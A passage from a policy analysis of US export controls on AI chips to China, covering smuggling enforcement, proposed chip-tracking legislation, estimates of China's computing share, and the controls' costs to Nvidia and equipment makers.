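Koren and Spicher, of CSIS, point to the trade truce that President Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October 2025 to explain why there were few new listings in 2026. After the truce, Commerce paused export-control actions affecting China. Commerce also suspended for a year its rule covering companies at least half owned by a listed party, which had reached an estimated 20,000 companies in China. Less smuggling could also lead to fewer listings, but because of the truce, the 2026 count is better evidence of the state of US-China diplomacy than of how much smuggling took place.

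The pause also weakened enforcement. Smuggling networks keep changing their intermediaries, and a blacklisted company can rename itself. BIS listed Tenco Technology, a supplier to Iranian weapons makers, in 2019 and had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 to keep up with its new names. Six of BIS's seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 concerned Entity List violations, so investigators have fewer violations to find when the list is out of date.

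Commerce and Justice instead point to prosecutions and penalties. Their joint statement on Megaspeed cited 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations and an eighteen-fold rise in penalties over the Biden years, but didn't give the underlying sums. Prosecutors brought another case in early October, charging a Californian man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. But prosecutions can rise because of more smuggling, better detection or more willing prosecutors, and published figures don't separate these causes.

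The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, could bring BIS more informants by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The sponsor's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. Deals of that size involve many employees, any of whom could report them. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed the House's approval. It would also add to the work of BIS, which already had a large backlog of licence applications.

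### Checking where a chip is

Site visits are the traditional way to confirm that a buyer still has its chips. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors about servers that had already gone to China. A visit is therefore good evidence only if inspectors confirm that the machines are genuine and working.

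A chip could also report its own location. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes the data centres of Johor and excludes mainland China. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because networks add delays. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted area more easily than it can prove that the owner has broken the rules. It also does not show who is renting the chip.

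American chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Head Topics reports that Nvidia had confirmed three months earlier that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, said Nvidia's staff had told him the measures were possible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

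Nvidia's own conduct has since made the objection hard to sustain. According to Eastland, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track processors for American government audits. Hard questions remain, such as how to treat chips sold earlier and what happens when a customer's chips stop reporting.

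#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, and in early December congressional leaders agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.

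The definition of a mechanism is broad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, under which both location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports in *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* that the committee's version did not require companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off, accepted some existing business practices as sufficient, and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

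Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The objection is sound, although the quoted wording would not stop Commerce from demanding surprise visits. The Act's value will depend on which mechanism the department chooses, and the department was slow to decide in Megaspeed's case.

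Location checks serve two of the purposes of chip controls particularly well. They make it harder to move hardware to a rival, and they give governments a record of where computing power is, including in countries where buyers need no licence. A regulator mainly concerned with selling American hardware may worry that buyers will resent the monitoring and choose Huawei.

### China's share of the world's computing power

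Epoch's figures also allow a rough estimate of China's share of the world's computing power. The 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's stock, so the total must be around 22 million. China's 1.9 million would be 8 or 9 percent of that total. Without smuggling, its share would have been between 5 and 6 percent.

These percentages are based on peak arithmetic speed, which ignores memory and software, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns. A stock that includes Huawei chips, smuggled Blackwells and older Nvidia models would be harder to use than the same amount of uniform hardware. The percentages also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

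A government trying to keep a lead would hope for a share this low, but American chip controls are only one cause of it. American companies have been spending so much on data centres that China's share would have fallen anyway. Beijing has itself limited purchases of the H20 and H200. Chinese manufacturers also cannot make enough AI chips, partly because of separate American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

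#### Huawei's output

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The article attributes the dominance of Western hardware to China's inability to manufacture AI chips in volume. It estimated that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled, far fewer than the 169,000 that Epoch later estimated for the same year.

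Counting chips can exaggerate Nvidia's advantage, because many of the million were H20s, which have about 15 percent of an H100's total processing performance. A million H20s would equal only about 150,000 H100s. By the same measure, all the H20s that China imported before the April 2025 restriction, worth almost $18 billion, equalled about 220,000 H100s, a third of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips.

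Critics of the controls predict that they will help Huawei catch up, while Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's. That forecast may prove wrong, and Anthropic favours stricter controls. Even an accurate forecast would not show how Huawei would have done without the controls. Tighter rules on chips may have increased its sales while tighter rules on equipment limited its production, and total output shows only the combined effect.

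Washington began loosening its rules in July 2025, which might have provided a cleaner test. If the controls had been protecting Huawei, Chinese buyers should have gone back to Nvidia. Beijing's import restrictions prevented that, so the low sales that followed are weak evidence of what Chinese companies wanted.

#### Signs of shortage

Grey-market prices are some of the best evidence that the controls make chips harder to get. Epoch notes that smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. In one case, chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, a $180 million order sold for $230 million. Buyers probably wouldn't pay such premiums if they could get enough chips legally. But part of the premium pays smugglers for their risk, and a worldwide shortage would raise prices even without controls.

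Chinese laboratories' own accounts are less reliable. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Congress that if DeepSeek admitted to training on H100s in its own data centre, it would be admitting to breaking American law. A laboratory therefore has a reason to claim that it managed with weaker hardware. If false, that claim gives a misleading picture of both the controls and the skill of its engineers. A laboratory that wants Washington to allow more chip sales has a reason instead to stress its shortage.

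### The gap between Chinese and American models

The gap in model quality seems the most direct measure, since the first controls aimed to keep China from building frontier AI, but it is also the hardest to attribute to chips.

If each doubling of computing power takes six months, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power should be about 20 months behind. DeepSeek's January 2025 model was much closer than that to the best American models. Better algorithms, which let a laboratory get more from each chip, could explain some of the difference, as could training a model on the outputs of an American one. Laboratories can also concentrate their chips on one project, so a country's total stock doesn't determine how much computation goes into its best model. China's legal purchases also matter. Allen notes that Nvidia sold China "an enormous number" of A800s and H800s, near-frontier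 chips designed to stay within the 2022 limits, before BIS closed that loophole a year later.

Rented chips could also explain a strong Alibaba model. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports a letter in which Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell cited reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. In that case, the model's strength may be evidence of a gap in the controls rather than evidence that chips are unimportant.

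Stricter chip controls could reopen the gap if rented or smuggled chips closed it, but they will achieve less than their supporters hope if algorithms did. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives researchers a chance to test these explanations. If rented chips helped close the gap, the companies that relied on them should fall behind other Chinese laboratories during 2027, unless Huawei or the licensed H200s make up the loss. If both groups keep pace with American models, algorithms and copying become the more likely explanation.

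A government that wants to sell American technology would look instead at the share of foreign customers who use Chinese models. That share could rise even if the gap in quality between American and Chinese models stayed the same, because a cheaper model that anyone can download may be good enough for most work.

### What the controls cost sellers

According to Allen, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year to October 2023, when the A800 and H800 were still legal. China then bought almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, and it has told investors to expect nothing from China in future.

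The size of the loss depends on what Nvidia would have sold otherwise. If H20 sales had continued at about $4.5 billion a quarter (the $18 billion spread over a year), they would have equalled about 4 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in its latest quarter. Companies asked BIS to let them sell 3.4 million chips to China, which would be worth $85 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. That is closer to a ceiling on Nvidia's loss than an estimate of it, because applicants had reason to ask for more than they expected to get and AMD would have received some of the money.

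Neither figure supports the claim that the controls have left Nvidia short of money for research, because its data-centre revenue has kept growing with little Chinese business. The loss of Chinese sales would matter more in a slump, or if Chinese companies got used to Huawei's software and stopped wanting Nvidia's chips. A single quarter's accounts would not show that shift.

Nvidia's position in China has weakened since 2024, when it delivered about five chips for every Ascend 910B that Huawei made. The US and Chinese governments have both restricted its sales, so critics who blame the decline only on Washington and officials who blame it only on Beijing each leave out a cause.

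Makers of chip equipment depend more on China than Nvidia now does. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. The Match Act, another measure in the defence package, would restrict what ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell there. American officials would negotiate with allied governments before imposing the controls from Washington. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. If the policy aims to build a coalition that shares the burden, its cost to an ally's leading company is a better test than Nvidia's revenue.

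### The companies that BIS exempted

There is no public evidence on whether the exempt companies in the Emirates have kept their chips from forbidden buyers and uses. Nobody has published an inspection, a count of the chips at G42's sites or a list of its customers since the exemption began in July 2026, and the July rule requires none of these. The absence of known violations is not reassuring, because cases take a long time to become public. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants about ten months after the shipments they describe in most detail. If someone had diverted chips from Abu Dhabi in the first week of the exemption, a case moving at the same speed would become public in May 2027, a month after the approvals for G42 and Core42 are due to expire.

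BIS could learn something sooner by repeating the comparison that raised suspicions about Megaspeed. Inspectors could count the chips at G42's sites and compare the total with the number Nvidia has sold for use there. Nvidia's tracking software might do some of this work if G42 counts as a neocloud, which is unclear from the announcement as reported. A matching count would show that the chips had stayed in place, but BIS would still need Core42's customer records to find out who was using them.

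BIS will at least have monthly reports on American companies in the five countries added in November, and the first is due on 1 December 2026. Officials, though probably not the public, will be able to see how quickly the exempt companies are adding computing power, but the reports don't cover who rents it.
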